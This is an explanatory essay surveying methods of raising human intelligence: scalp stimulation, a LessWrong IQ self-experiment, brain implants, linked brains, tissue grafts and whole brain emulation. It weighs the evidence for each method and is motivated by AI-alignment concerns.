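A device held against the head acts mainly on the region beneath it, whereas a drug reaches the whole brain. In principle, the device could strengthen a useful region without affecting the rest. Unlike implanted electrodes, these devices require no surgery, and laboratories have had most of them for years. A researcher could start using one next month, but it is uncertain whether any of them raises intelligence enough to be useful.

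### How the techniques work

A neuron fires when its voltage crosses a threshold. Some of these techniques raise the voltage enough to make neurons fire, and others only bring it closer to the threshold.

| Technique | What reaches the brain | How precisely one can aim it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct current | A steady current, usually 1 to 2 milliamps, between electrodes on the scalp | Several centimetres |
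| Alternating current | A weak current that reverses at a chosen rhythm | Several centimetres |
| Random noise current | A weak current that fluctuates unpredictably, often at 100 to 640 cycles a second | Several centimetres |
| Magnetic pulses | Brief pulses from a coil, which make currents flow in the tissue below | A centimetre or two, mostly near the surface |
| Focused ultrasound | Sound waves that meet at one point | A few millimetres, even deep in the brain |
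| Neurofeedback | Nothing; the device only measures activity | Depends on the scanner |

The three kinds of current are too weak to make a resting neuron fire. They mostly change how readily neurons respond to their usual inputs, and researchers use alternating current to try to synchronize neurons with a particular brain rhythm. A magnetic pulse is strong enough to make neurons fire, and over the right spot it makes a person's thumb twitch. A train of pulses can raise or lower a region's activity for up to about an hour. Ultrasound seems to work by pushing on neurons mechanically, though researchers still disagree about the details. In neurofeedback, people watch a live measurement of their brain activity, perhaps as a bar on a screen, and learn by trial and error which mental states raise it.

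Even the smallest of these targets contains hundreds of thousands of neurons with different functions. A device can raise or lower a region's activity, but it can't single out the neurons involved in one idea. Algernon's law also gives reason to distrust simple changes like turning an existing system up or down.

### Practised tasks and general ability

Researchers have often combined direct current with brain training. *Transcranial direct current stimulation combined with cognitive training for working memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) pooled 23 randomised trials in healthy adults. Everyone trained, but some people got a sham current, which typically fades out after the first few seconds of tingling. The real current added 0.42 SDs to performance on the tasks people had practised. On other working-memory tasks it added 0.13 SDs, which was not statistically significant and would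 be about 2 points on an IQ scale.

The gap between those two figures could be due to chance, since only nine trials measured the practised tasks. The unpractised tasks were also memory tests, some of them very similar to the training, so even the smaller figure is weak evidence about general intelligence. Wang and colleagues rated only one of 40 sets of results as having a low risk of bias. They also mention a preregistered experiment in which direct current did not improve visual working memory.

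The other techniques have similar or thinner evidence. *A meta-analysis showing improved cognitive performance in healthy young adults* (Lee, Lee and Kang, 2023) combined 56 studies of alternating current and found small effects. In 2014 Bruce Luber and Sarah Lisanby reviewed more than 60 experiments in which magnetic pulses had made people faster or more accurate at something. They were collecting successes, so their count can't show how often the method fails. Ultrasound has barely been tested. In 2014 Wynn Legon and colleagues aimed it at the brain's touch area and made people slightly better at telling whether one point or two were touching a finger.

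Neurofeedback is hard to judge without a convincing fake version to compare it with, and many studies lack one. In a double-blind trial published in 2021, more than 140 children with ADHD received either real or fake neurofeedback, and both groups improved by about the same amount.

The devices also have many settings. Santander, Leslie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards optimized methodological parameters for maximizing the behavioral effects*, examined ten features of direct-current experiments because nobody had established which choices work best. A better protocol may exist, but having so many options also lets researchers try several and publish only the one that worked.

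Striking results in this area are worth checking against the raw data. *Never Cross a River Four Feet Deep on Average* describes a study in which light flickering in time with a person's own brain waves seemed to speed up learning. A $32,000 replication did not find the effect. According to the essay, summary statistics had obscured the original data, and reading that data carefully would have exposed the problem for free.

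### A trial on learning arithmetic

One of the better recent experiments stimulated the brain with random electrical noise. *Functional connectivity and GABAergic signaling modulate the enhancement effect of neurostimulation* (Zacharopoulos, Dehghani and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 72 healthy adults aged 18 to 30 to three groups of 24. One group received the noise over the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, another received it over the parietal cortex, further back, and the third received a sham. Neither the participants nor the experimenters knew who was getting real stimulation.

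Everyone practised two kinds of arithmetic for 30 minutes a day over five days. In one they learned and applied a new procedure, and in the other they memorised answers without knowing how to work them out. The researchers measured how quickly people reached correct answers.

Prefrontal noise made people faster at the procedure but not at the memorised answers. Parietal noise had no significant effect on either. In the fitted model, the prefrontal group was about 0.45 seconds faster per problem on the first day than the sham group, which took about 2.9 seconds. By the fifth day the advantage was only about 0.12 seconds. This narrowing just missed statistical significance, but it suggests that the noise did more to help people learn the procedure sooner than to improve their final speed.

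The stimulation mainly helped people whose frontal and parietal activity was less synchronized in a scan beforehand. Such people learned slowly in the sham group, but with noise stimulation of the prefrontal cortex they did as well as people with stronger connections, or better.

One possible reason is stochastic resonance, in which noise makes a weak signal easier to detect. Suppose a neuron fires when its input reaches 10 and the signal provides only 8. Noise that varies between −3 and +3 will sometimes lift the total past 10 when the signal is present, but never when it is absent. A neuron whose signal is already 14 fires without the noise, so it gains nothing. The scans gave little support for this explanation, because the noise did not reliably change the brain chemicals the researchers expected it to.

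Zacharopoulos and colleagues found no evidence that working memory had improved, and they suspect the noise helped people stay focused on a demanding task. An earlier trial led by one of the same researchers showed a similar pattern. According to *Electrical noise stimulation enhances math learning skills*, the only people who improved were those whose brains had at first responded weakly to mathematics.

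The University of Surrey's press release *Neurotechnology reverses biological disadvantage in maths learning* (2025) presented the new result as hope for people at risk of falling behind. That use is sensible, but the result is discouraging for the pessimists, because the researchers they want to help probably don't learn arithmetic slowly. With 24 people in each group, though, the finding about who benefits is less secure than the average effect.

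### "Increasing IQ is trivial"

George3d6 (2024), a contributor to the forum LessWrong, reported in *Increasing IQ is trivial* that he had raised his own IQ by 13 points in 14 days. He spent about three hours a day and $400 on anything that looked promising, apart from stimulants and memory games. The programme included near-infrared light, upside-down exercises, breathing techniques, massage, meditation and supplements. He hoped that much of it would increase blood flow to the brain.

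He took four tests before and after the programme: a full-scale IQ test, Mensa's public test and two versions of Raven's matrices, which involve completing a pattern of shapes. His non-verbal scores rose by an average of 12.6 points. A housemate who didn't follow the programme took the same tests and was promised money for every point gained. The housemate's scores rose by 3.2 points.

Readers soon found problems. Both people had retaken identical tests, and one critic said the first test shows people the answers to many of its spatial questions once they finish. The critic also noticed that George3d6 had taken longer the second time, 115 minutes in total instead of 93. The housemate's total fell from 128 minutes to 109. George3d6's verbal score dropped by 16 points. He blamed an interruption and added that English is not his first language.

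He replied that having a control dealt with these problems, and that switching tests would have been a mistake because different tests' results don't agree well enough. But a control corrects for practice only if both people remember the questions equally well and spend their time in the same way. With only one person on each side, nobody can tell whether they did.

Seventeen days later he published more data in *Increasing IQ by 10 points is possible*. Three people in San Francisco had tried the programme, and one had dropped out. The other two gained 11.2 and 9.6 points on the non-verbal parts. With his own result included, the average gain was 11.1. Seven controls gained an average of 7.0, and one of them gained 14.2, more than anyone who had done the programme. Most of the improvement therefore came from retaking the tests or trying harder.

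That left a difference of 4.1 points, which was barely statistically significant. The comparison still included George3d6 and his housemate, whose scores had prompted the study. The new participants alone gained 10.4 points with the programme and 7.6 without it, a difference of 2.8 that depends on two people.

George3d6 considered 4.1 points a worst-case estimate because he had deliberately favoured the controls. He paid some of them $40 to $100 per point and had two retake the tests after one day, while they still remembered the questions. This is a reasonable argument, but the treated people also had a motive to do well, since they knew they were in the treatment group and had given up hours every day for two weeks.

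He would not publish full instructions, because he thought almost everyone would carry them out badly. He sent them to about 20 people who wanted to replicate the result, but none went through with it. He later said he had data on 17 people, six of whom had started the programme, and that it looked good. He promised to publish everything within a month or two, but did not answer further requests in the thread for an update.

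A commenter who had helped build a website for such self-experiments recommended that participants take short, simple tests every day for a few weeks before starting a treatment, then go on and off it several times. Until people have spent tens of hours on a test, practice usually affects their scores more than the treatment does. In the site's own experiments, meditation, supplements and exercise had roughly no effect on scores or lowered them slightly. The clear improvements came from removing a handicap, such as tiredness.

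### Better days or better ideas?

The same commenter pointed out that taking a test makes people more alert. Someone who has been working sluggishly during the afternoon will perform close to their best for an hour if given a puzzle. A treatment that improved people's work on ordinary afternoons might therefore leave their test scores unchanged.

In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen draws a similar distinction to explain his doubts about magnetic pulses and ultrasound. He says they might calm a trauma response, or add noise that disrupts an unhelpful state of mind. But people sometimes reach their best without stimulation, so removing a hindrance would mainly let them reach it more often.

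This is his guess, and the arithmetic experiment is consistent with it, since the noise helped mainly those who would otherwise have learned slowly. But an arithmetic exercise can't measure anyone's best ideas. More good days would also help a researcher who was already close to an answer.

He would welcome a weak method that clearly worked, even though it would refute much of his case against such methods. He would rather people develop more precise stimulators than pursue small gains with imprecise ones, because people learn little from imprecise ones about how to get large gains.

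### Could one switch off rationalization?

Rationalization may be the hindrance most worth removing. Yudkowsky and Soares fear that researchers fail by talking themselves into bad plans. If so, a researcher who stopped rationalizing would be more useful even without a higher IQ. Yudkowsky proposes disabling the brain circuitry behind rationalization, which requires knowing where it is.

In 2006, Drew Westen and colleagues scanned the brains of committed Democrats and Republicans while they read about their own candidate contradicting himself. Several regions involved in emotion and conflict became more active as people explained the contradiction away. Scans like these can't show which of the regions a person needs in order to rationalize.

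Disrupting a region is a better test. In 2012 Tali Sharot and colleagues asked people to estimate their chances of various misfortunes, told them the true averages and asked again. People usually adjust their estimates more when the news is good. After magnetic pulses to the left inferior frontal gyrus, an area of cortex near the temple, participants adjusted as much for bad news as for good. In 2015 Keise Izuma and colleagues disrupted a different area, near the top of the frontal lobes, and weakened a related habit of coming to like something more after choosing it.

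These results make Yudkowsky's idea less far-fetched than it sounds, but the effects were brief and measured on narrow laboratory tasks. Critics have also argued that the scoring in experiments like Sharot's can make unbiased people appear biased. The area she disrupted helps people produce speech, and *Partially dissociative role of the left inferior frontal gyrus* investigates its role in logical reasoning. This supports Yudkowsky's own worry that the circuits behind rationalization have useful functions.

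Permanent brain damage often makes reasoning worse. Some people with injuries to the right side of the brain insist that a paralysed arm is fine and invent reasons for not moving it. Damage low in the frontal lobes can lead people to describe events that never happened and believe they did. After surgeons cut the connection between the two hemispheres, patients will confidently explain an action that the right hemisphere started, even though the left hemisphere, which usually controls speech, had no information about the cause. These cases suggest that some brain regions readily produce explanations and others normally help to reject the bad ones. If so, it may be better to strengthen those checks than to cut any part of the brain.

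Yudkowsky's gentler version, which uses neurofeedback, avoids that danger. It would need a signal that reliably shows when a particular person is rationalizing at a given moment, but the experiments so far have averaged over many people and many trials. To find such a signal, experimenters would need many examples of people they already knew were rationalizing. Loyal partisans can provide these during an election, but in alignment research people would first have to agree on which arguments were rationalizations.

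## Could implants, linked brains or added tissue raise intelligence?

Devices that work through the scalp affect hundreds of thousands of neurons at once. An electrode inside the brain can detect the activity of single neurons, and living cells placed there can grow their own connections to the brain. Both require surgery, so doctors have tried them in people only to study or treat disease and injury.

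Those who hope to use these tools for intelligence amplification have proposed four kinds of connection, which would help in different ways.

| Connection | How it might make someone better at hard problems | Closest experiment so far |
|---|---|---|
| Brain to computer | The computer does part of the thinking or supplies information the senses handle badly | A memory implant in people with epilepsy |
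| One brain region to another | Distant regions exchange more than the brain's own fibres allow | Artificial links in monkeys and injured rats |
| One person's brain to another's | Two people share ideas that are hard to put into words | Yes-or-no signals between players of a simple game |
| Brain to extra living tissue | The person has more neurons to think with | Human tissue grafted into rats |

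### Connecting a brain to a computer

The best current implants help people who have lost control of their muscles. In September 2026 Paradromics, a company in Texas, announced that a woman with motor neuron disease had used its implant to choose her own words and talk to her grandchildren by phone. In November the FDA allowed Neuralink to start a pivotal trial, whose results can support an application to sell a device. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that more than 30 people had already taken part in Neuralink's work.

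These implants detect the movements someone is trying to make and turn them into speech or commands. A healthy researcher can already talk and type, so in *Prosthetic connectivity* (tsvibt, 2022), Benson-Tilsen considered other uses. Someone might adjust a calculation by thought while watching the result, which could make practical some work that is now too laborious. An implant might also deliver data that the eyes handle badly, such as many numbers for each point in a scene, where colour vision supplies about three. He thought a built-in compass or infrared vision would be interesting but not worth brain surgery.

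His more ambitious idea is to train a machine learning model on a stream of signals from the brain. The model would predict what the same neurons will do up to five seconds later and send the prediction back to the brain. This might resemble having a more powerful cerebellum, a region that helps with timing and coordination. His usual objection to computers in the head is that nobody knows what to program them to do. This design would partly avoid that problem because the model would learn its task from the brain. But he could not say whether any such device would make a person much smarter.

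In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues tested something fairly close to this design in epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus, a region needed for forming memories. They modelled how activity in one part of the hippocampus led to activity in the next when a patient remembered something correctly. They then stimulated the second part with the pattern the model predicted, and the patients' memory for pictures improved by about 35 percent. Epilepsy often damages memory, so the implant may have been restoring what the patients had lost. The method also depended on knowing what a correct answer looked like, which nobody knows for an unsolved alignment problem.

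### Bandwidth or thinking speed?

Jed McCaleb, who co-founded the payment companies Ripple and Stellar, made a much stronger case for interfaces in *We have to Upgrade* (2023). He argued that AGI seems inevitable and that people as they are now would soon lose control of it. He thought that even if alignment worked for a while, people would not be wise enough to use the power it gave them. He concluded that humans have to become superintelligent too, probably by connecting their brains to machines. He suggested that people might end up like the amygdala, an old part of the brain involved in emotion, attached to a vast new cortex.

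He guessed that an upgrade was about 15 years away and that people would lose control of AI in about six, so he wanted to speed up work on interfaces and slow down AI. AE Studio, a software company that had worked on interfaces for similar reasons, later began working on alignment itself.

Carl Shulman, who has long studied advanced AI, replied that enhanced people could keep up with AI for a few weeks or months at most. In a partnership between a person and an AI, the AI would keep improving while the brain stayed much the same, so the AI would soon do nearly all the work. He thought enhancement could help only by improving early decisions, such as how to align the first AGI. Yudkowsky and Soares want enhancement for much the same purpose, but Shulman doubted that interfaces would provide much of it before AGI arrived.

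Shulman also thought that people are limited more by how fast they think than by how fast they communicate. A helpful AI can understand ordinary speech, and nobody should give an AI they distrust direct access to their brain. He saw more promise in interfaces as a way for American and Chinese leaders to prove that they were telling the truth about an AI treaty.

In 2024 the Caltech neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister published an estimate that supports his point about speed. They calculated that people's deliberate behaviour conveys about 10 bits per second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. For example, a very fast typist types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits per second. Memory contests and video games give similar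 figures, although the senses take in roughly a billion bits per second. Zheng and Meister suggested using a telephone instead of a Neuralink implant, because they expected a person with the implant to communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second too.

Paradromics' *Platform* advertises a data rate of more than 200 bits per second. The company measured this in sheep by playing them tones and working out from their brain activity which tones they had heard. The test shows how much information the hardware can carry, but a person who makes decisions at 10 bits per second might have no use for the extra capacity.

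Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski objected in 2025 that the estimate leaves out much of what a brain does. Just to keep a person upright, it must constantly process information from the muscles and joints. The estimate also measures only a person's output, not the thinking behind it. A mathematician who thinks for a month and then writes a two-page proof has an output close to zero bits per second. The estimate is therefore a good reason to doubt that a faster link to a computer would help a healthy person much, but it is little evidence about whether sending more information between parts of the brain would.

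Shulman's other objection, that much of the difference in people's abilities arises in early brain development, applies to all four designs. Cochlear implants, which send sound signals to the hearing nerve, give some idea of how serious it is. Adults who lost their hearing late in life usually learn to understand speech through one within months, while adults who were born deaf and never had an implant as children usually gain much less. A mature brain can learn to use a new source of signals, but it seems to do so best when it already has the circuits to interpret them, and nobody has such circuits for signals from a second brain.

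### Wiring a brain to itself

In the simplest version of Benson-Tilsen's design for linking distant brain regions, surgeons put recording electrodes in one region and stimulating electrodes in another. When a neuron near a recording electrode fires, the device sends a signal by wire or radio to a stimulating electrode, which makes nearby neurons fire. He suggests switching on only a few connections at a time, so that the brain can adapt and problems show up while they are small.

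Benson-Tilsen expects a benefit because of white matter, the long nerve fibres that carry signals between distant brain regions and the fatty insulation that speeds those signals up. White matter makes up about a tenth of a rodent's brain but half of a human's, according to *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*. The fibres take up space and energy, so they must have given some evolutionary advantage. Benson-Tilsen infers that a lack of room for more fibres has limited human intelligence. He adds that wires could do the same job in less space, but marks that claim "citation needed".

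The comparison with rodents is weaker than it looks. In 2000 Kechen Zhang and Terrence Sejnowski compared 59 mammal species and found that white matter grows faster than grey matter as brains get larger. A bigger brain needs longer fibres to connect its parts, so having a high proportion of white matter is partly a result of size.

Another reason for doubt is that the brain may start with more connections than it needs and so have no use for extra ones, which Benson-Tilsen lists among his own worries. Anthony-Samuel LaMantia and Pasko Rakic found in 1990 that newborn rhesus monkeys have more than three times as many fibres in the corpus callosum, the main bridge between the two halves of the brain, as adults do. This loss suggests that adult brains aren't short of connections. But lack of space could also explain it, because the lost fibres are thin and mostly uninsulated, and keeping them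 all in adult form would take up much more room.

Implants also provide few connections compared with the brain's own. He reports that the human corpus callosum contains more than 200 million fibres. Today's implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections, less than one for every 20,000 of those fibres. He thinks a million or more would be necessary, but even a million would add only about half a percent. If the new connections duplicated links the brain already has, it is hard to see how they could produce a researcher far beyond anyone alive.

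Some people born without a corpus callosum have IQs in the normal range, but they often have trouble with complex, unfamiliar problems. This gives Benson-Tilsen's idea some support, since those are the problems the pessimists care about. But these people's brains developed other routes as they grew, so they don't show what adding fibres to an adult brain would do.

Fewer connections might have a larger effect if they joined regions that barely communicate now. *Prosthetic connectivity* suggests that tens of thousands could be enough. They might carry signals from the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning and reasoning, to the visual cortex, which could then find patterns in a train of thought as it does in a scene. Or they might link regions that learn long sequences of movement to regions involved in abstract thought. A person might then learn to assemble ideas that are useful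 only when complete, much as a pianist learns a difficult passage.

A forum reader suggested that a new link between brain regions might do a lot with only tens of thousands of connections, because GPT-3, a language model from 2020, passes only about 12,000 numbers between its layers for each piece of text. The comparison is loose, because GPT-3's layers were trained together on an enormous amount of text, while the link would join two brain regions that had developed without it.

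Animal experiments show that artificial links can at least change a brain. In 2006 Andrew Jackson, Jaideep Mavoori and Eberhard Fetz fitted monkeys with a chip that recorded a neuron at one spot in the motor cortex and stimulated a second spot whenever that neuron fired. After a day or two, stimulating the first spot produced movements more like those from the second, and the change lasted for more than a week after they turned off the link. In 2013 David Guggenmos and colleagues used a similar device in rats to connect regions on either side of a brain injury, and the rats regained most of their ability to reach for food. No experiment of this kind has made a healthy animal better than normal at solving problems.

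### How many neurons can electrodes reach?

Neuralink's N1 implant has just over 1,000 electrodes, according to NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*. In 2024 Precision Neuroscience, a rival founded by a Neuralink co-founder, placed 4,096 electrodes on a human brain, which PC Gamer's *A new brain-computer interface from the co-founder of Neuralink* described as a record. Precision's electrodes lie on the brain's surface, where each picks up the combined activity of many neurons.

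The number of neurons that can be recorded at once has grown steadily but slowly. In 2011 Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording looked at 56 studies from five decades and found that the maximum had doubled about every 7.4 years. They predicted recordings of about 1,000 neurons within 15 years, and Musacchio (2026), in *Revisiting the Moore’s law of Neuroscience, 15 years later*, finds that this prediction has largely come true. In *accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021), xcorr notes that Stevenson later lowered the estimated doubling time to six years, and asks whether progress is speeding up.

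The extrapolation multiplies the number of doublings needed to reach a target by the doubling time. Going from 10,000 neurons to a million takes about 6.6 doublings, or 49 years at 7.4 years each. The table starts from 10,000 neurons in 2023, a figure that Sumner Norman, an organiser of that year's neurotechnology workshop, called optimistic.

| Neurons recorded at once | Doubling every 7.4 years | Doubling every 6 years |
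|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2072 | 2063 |
| 100 million, about a mouse brain | 2121 | 2103 |
| 100 billion, about a human brain | 2195 | 2163 |

Norman himself gave 2030 for the mouse and 2104 for the human, but those dates don't follow from his assumptions.

Companies promise to move much faster. According to a second-hand account in McGill's *2026 Annual Report*, Neuralink plans more than 3,000 channels in 2026, 10,000 in 2027 and 25,000 in 2028. Since it had about 1,000 in 2024, the count would have to double roughly every ten months. At that pace an implant would have a million channels by about 2033. The later dates from the long-term trend seem a safer guide, because they are based on results rather than mostly on a plan. But academic laboratories set that trend, and it may not last now that a great deal of money has entered the field.

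All these dates concern when the hardware might exist. Even if a million good connections became available in 2033, they might not make anyone better at philosophy.

Electrodes also damage the brain. Meister, the neuroscientist behind the 10-bit estimate, proposed the "butcher number", the number of neurons an electrode destroys for each one it records. Norman puts it at about 200 for the Utah array, a bed of stiff needles that researchers have used in people for two decades, and about 2.5 for Neuropixels, a slimmer probe used mostly in animals. Recording a whole brain would require a butcher number of zero, and Norman doesn't think electrodes can reach that while still picking up single neurons.

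A million connections is a much easier target. With Utah arrays, recording a million neurons would destroy about 200 million, more than 1 percent of the roughly 16 billion in the human cortex. With Neuropixels, it would destroy about 2.5 million, or 0.016 percent. Benson-Tilsen worries about losing 0.1 percent, several times the loss with Neuropixels. Bente Pakkenberg and Hans Jørgen Gundersen estimated in 1997 that adults lose about 85,000 cortical neurons a day, so 2.5 million is about a month's normal loss.

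The real harm would be worse than this suggests. Each connection also needs a way to stimulate a neuron, which might double the damage. The losses would be concentrated in the regions one most wanted to improve, and surgery can also cause bleeding and infection. Still, the butcher number is a much stronger argument against using electrodes to copy a brain than against using them to add a million links.

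Keeping the electrodes working is also hard. McGill reports that as many as 85 percent of the threads shifted in an early Neuralink participant, although software changes kept the implant usable. In *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, Tu (2026) finds that studies of implants are small and hard to compare, and advises against treating any design as generally safe. Paralysed people may reasonably accept that uncertainty to speak again, but a healthy researcher would risk harming an already excellent brain without knowing how much they would gain.

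### Linking two people

Benson-Tilsen's guesses imply that linking two people's brains might take only about 10,000 connections. Neuralink hopes to reach that range soon, so this could be the brain-to-brain design that can be tried soonest. Yudkowsky's clusters of 64 people would be a larger version.

Experimenters have so far sent very little information from one human brain to another. In 2019 Linxing Jiang, Rajesh Rao and colleagues connected people in groups of three to play a game like Tetris. Two players could see the whole screen and decided whether a falling block should turn. Sensors on their scalps detected the decision. If it was yes, a magnetic pulse made the third player, who could not see where the block would land, perceive a flash of light. The five groups made the right move 81 percent of the time. Each message carried at most one bit, and speaking would have been quicker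 and more reliable.

In 2015 Miguel Nicolelis's group connected several rats more closely. They implanted electrodes in the rats' brains, sent them signals at the same time and combined their brain activity to sort patterns. The linked rats did as well as single rats or better. But the researchers designed the tasks and the way of combining the answers, and pooling several noisy answers usually improves accuracy even when the individuals aren't connected.

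Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins joined at the head, are a natural case of linked brains. A bridge of tissue connects their thalami, which relay signals from the senses, and the twins seem to share some sensations, including some of what the other sees. Nobody has reported that the bridge makes them unusually good at solving problems, but a link between regions used for abstract thought might have a different effect.

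Two linked adults would also have to learn a shared code through the implant, because their neurons represent the same idea in different ways. The halves of one brain learn each other's signals as they grow up together. Language is already a shared code, and Christophe Coupé and colleagues found in 2019 that speakers of 17 languages convey about 39 bits per second on average. A useful link would have to convey something that speech cannot, such as a half-formed idea or a sense that an argument has gone wrong. This is possible, and Benson-Tilsen hopes for it, but no experiment has tested it.

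### Adding living tissue

An organoid is a small clump of tissue, grown from stem cells, that develops some of the structure of an organ. In 2022 Omer Revah, Sergiu Pașca and colleagues put human brain organoids into the brains of newborn rats. The tissue grew until it filled about a third of one hemisphere, and its neurons became far larger than those left in a dish. Some responded when the researchers moved the rat's whiskers. The researchers had also made the human neurons sensitive to light, and after about two weeks of training they could make a rat lick for water by switching those neurons on with light.

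This is good evidence that added human neurons can receive signals from a brain and influence what an animal does. But the rats did not become noticeably cleverer, and they were only days old when they received the grafts, an age when the brain is still forming its connections. Isaac Chen's group at the University of Pennsylvania later grafted organoids into adult rats, and some of the new neurons responded to what the rats saw. So an adult brain can accept new tissue, but these rats had damage to the visual cortex that left space for the graft.

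Added cells seem to have improved learning in one experiment. In 2013 Steven Goldman, Maiken Nedergaard and colleagues gave newborn mice human precursors of glia, the cells that support and regulate neurons. As adults, the mice learned faster than normal on several tests. Human glia are larger and more complex than a mouse's own, which may explain the gain. People already have human glia, so the treatment has no obvious equivalent for researchers.

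Surgeons have transplanted brain cells into people for decades, mostly to treat Parkinson's disease, in which neurons that produce dopamine die. Early transplants used fetal tissue. In a controlled trial that Curt Freed and colleagues published in 2001, younger patients improved somewhat, but about 15 percent of those who received transplants later developed severe involuntary movements. Newer trials use cells grown from stem cells. In 2025 Viviane Tabar and colleagues reported that 12 patients had received up to 2.7 million cells on each side of the brain. After 18 months the cells had caused no serious harm, and patients on the higher dose moved better on average. Because the trial had no placebo group, it tested safety better than benefit.

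Parkinson's is an unusually favourable case for transplants because the transplanted cells mainly have to release dopamine into the right area, and can help without forming a precise circuit. Neurons meant to improve reasoning would need to connect to the right cells and learn something useful. Benson-Tilsen's proposal also calls for at least 100 million neurons, nearly 20 times the highest dose in Tabar's trial. Adding 100 million would increase the number of neurons in the cortex by less than 1 percent.

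Keeping the extra tissue outside the skull would remove the limit on its size. In 2022 Brett Kagan and colleagues connected about 800,000 neurons in a dish to a simulated game of Pong and found that within minutes the neurons got better at returning the ball. But they played badly, and the experiment is a long way from growing tissue that could help a person think. Connecting such tissue to someone's brain would also have all the problems of electrodes.

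### Could other interfaces replace electrodes?

Norman agrees that electrodes won't scale, but he considers them only the first generation of interfaces. Researchers can already record far more neurons with light, by giving the neurons a gene that makes them glow when active and watching them through a microscope. Stringer and Pachitariu report in *Analysis methods for large-scale neuronal recordings* that this method has recorded hundreds of thousands of neurons at once in animals. But light scatters in brain tissue, so the microscope can image only the upper layers, and the method requires genetic changes to the neurons and a window in the skull.

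Ultrasound goes deeper and can detect the changes in blood flow that follow brain activity, with a resolution of about a tenth of a millimetre. A cube of human cortex that size contains a few dozen neurons. Zhang (2026), in *Applications of functional ultrasound brain-computer interfaces in neurological diseases*, notes that blood flow lags behind the neurons by one to two seconds and that systems that also write to the brain exist only as early demonstrations. That delay might be acceptable for showing someone their own state of mind, but it is far too long for a link between brain regions, which normally exchange signals within hundredths of a second.

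The skull also interferes with ultrasound. *Functional ultrasound imaging from scratch* (Mineault, 2026) describes how researchers have used ultrasound to record brain activity during operations and in a patient whose skull repair included a piece that lets sound through. In June, Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) presented a detailed picture of the blood vessels in a living person's brain, taken through an intact skull. That is progress, but the company had not yet measured brain activity.

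Living interfaces may be the best way to lower the butcher number. proto.life's *The Next Brain Implant is a Real Live Wire* (2018) describes how the bioengineer Kacy Cullen's team grew neurons with long fibres that could act as electrodes and respond to light. More recent designs put a layer of neurons on the surface of the brain and let them grow down into it. A device communicates with this layer, so no wires need to enter the cortex.

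Neuralink received a US patent on such a design in November. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes experiments in which the inventors put neurons from mouse embryos on the brains of adult mice. Eleven mice learned to raise or lower a tone by changing the activity of the added neurons. Sending information into the brain was harder, and only three of seven mice learned to respond when light activated the added neurons.

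Two of the patent's inventors later founded Science Corporation, which had somewhat better results. Its researchers loaded about 90,000 neurons into a grid of tiny wells, one per well, and placed it on a mouse's brain. Three weeks later about half the wells still held neurons. Five of nine mice learned to report when light activated the implanted neurons, as quickly as mice whose own neurons the researchers had made sensitive to light.

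These grafts already contain more cells than any human implant has electrodes. But the mice only had to notice whether many neurons were active together, so the experiment doesn't show that the brain could use tens of thousands of separate signals. Max Hodak, a co-founder of Science, said in November that the company hopes to test a living interface in a person within 16 months. It has chosen a disease to treat first but hasn't said which.

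## What would it take to emulate a researcher's brain?

Whole brain emulation would replace a living brain with a computer program, rather than add something to it as implants and grafts would. The program's makers would have to scan a particular researcher's brain to learn which neurons connect to which, and how strongly, because without this the program could not reproduce what that researcher has learned. To make the scanned network run, they would also have to learn the rules by which neurons respond to their inputs and change with experience.

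Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for emulation lists eleven levels of detail at which one might copy a brain, from whole regions down to the quantum behaviour of molecules. Most of the experts they consulted guessed that the right level lay somewhere between simple models of firing neurons and the chemistry inside each cell. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues) reviews the progress since then and still treats the right level as an open question.

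They also keep the roadmap's distinction between an emulation and a simulation. A simulation only has to produce the right behaviour, while an emulation has to produce it by the same internal process. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It may imitate the writer's style and opinions well, but if asked about a childhood memory that is not in the diary, it will probably make one up. A faithful emulation would either have the memory or report that it doesn't. The pessimists want a researcher who can solve problems that nobody has written about, so imitating the researcher's past work would probably not be enough.

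### Scanning a brain

Both of the main scanning methods destroy the brain, so nobody could scan a researcher this way and leave them alive.

In electron microscopy, technicians fix the brain's structure in place with chemicals and stain the tissue with heavy metals so that cell membranes show up. They then cut it into sections about 30 nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre) and take an image of each one. Software lines up the images and traces each neuron from section to section. It sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or joins two together, and people correct these mistakes by hand.

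In a cubic millimetre of human cortex, reviewers spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron they corrected. At that rate, correcting the brain's 86 billion neurons would take 300 billion hours. Software is improving quickly, and Zanichelli and colleagues put the total cost per neuron at about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish, compared with $16,500 for the first worm. Even at $100 each, a human brain's neurons would cost $8.6 trillion. Schons's *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* puts the current cost at more than $1,000 for a mouse neuron, which is larger and harder to trace than a zebrafish neuron.

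Electron microscopes also show very little about which proteins a synapse contains. Some of these proteins are receptors, which detect the chemical the other neuron releases and determine that chemical's effect. Dopamine, for example, makes some neurons easier to excite and others harder, depending on their receptors. A perfect wiring diagram could therefore show that two neurons are connected without showing what effect one has on the other.

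Expansion microscopy can show both the brain's wiring and its proteins. Technicians soak the fixed tissue in a liquid that sets into a gel, and attach the tissue's molecules to the gel. They then loosen the tissue with chemicals and add water, which makes the gel swell to about 16 times its original size in each direction. An ordinary light microscope cannot separate details much closer than 300 nanometres, but after the swelling it can separate details that were about 20 nanometres apart in the original brain. Technicians can also add fluorescent antibodies that stick to particular proteins. One round of staining can show perhaps four to six kinds of protein, and repeated rounds might show 20. As of October 2025, according to Schons, nobody had produced a complete wiring diagram with such labels.

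### How many microscopes?

A memo posted online in 2026 estimates how much equipment scanning a human brain would need. Its author relied mainly on Zanichelli and colleagues for the science. Claude, an AI model, did many of the calculations and wrote most of the appendices, so the numbers need checking.

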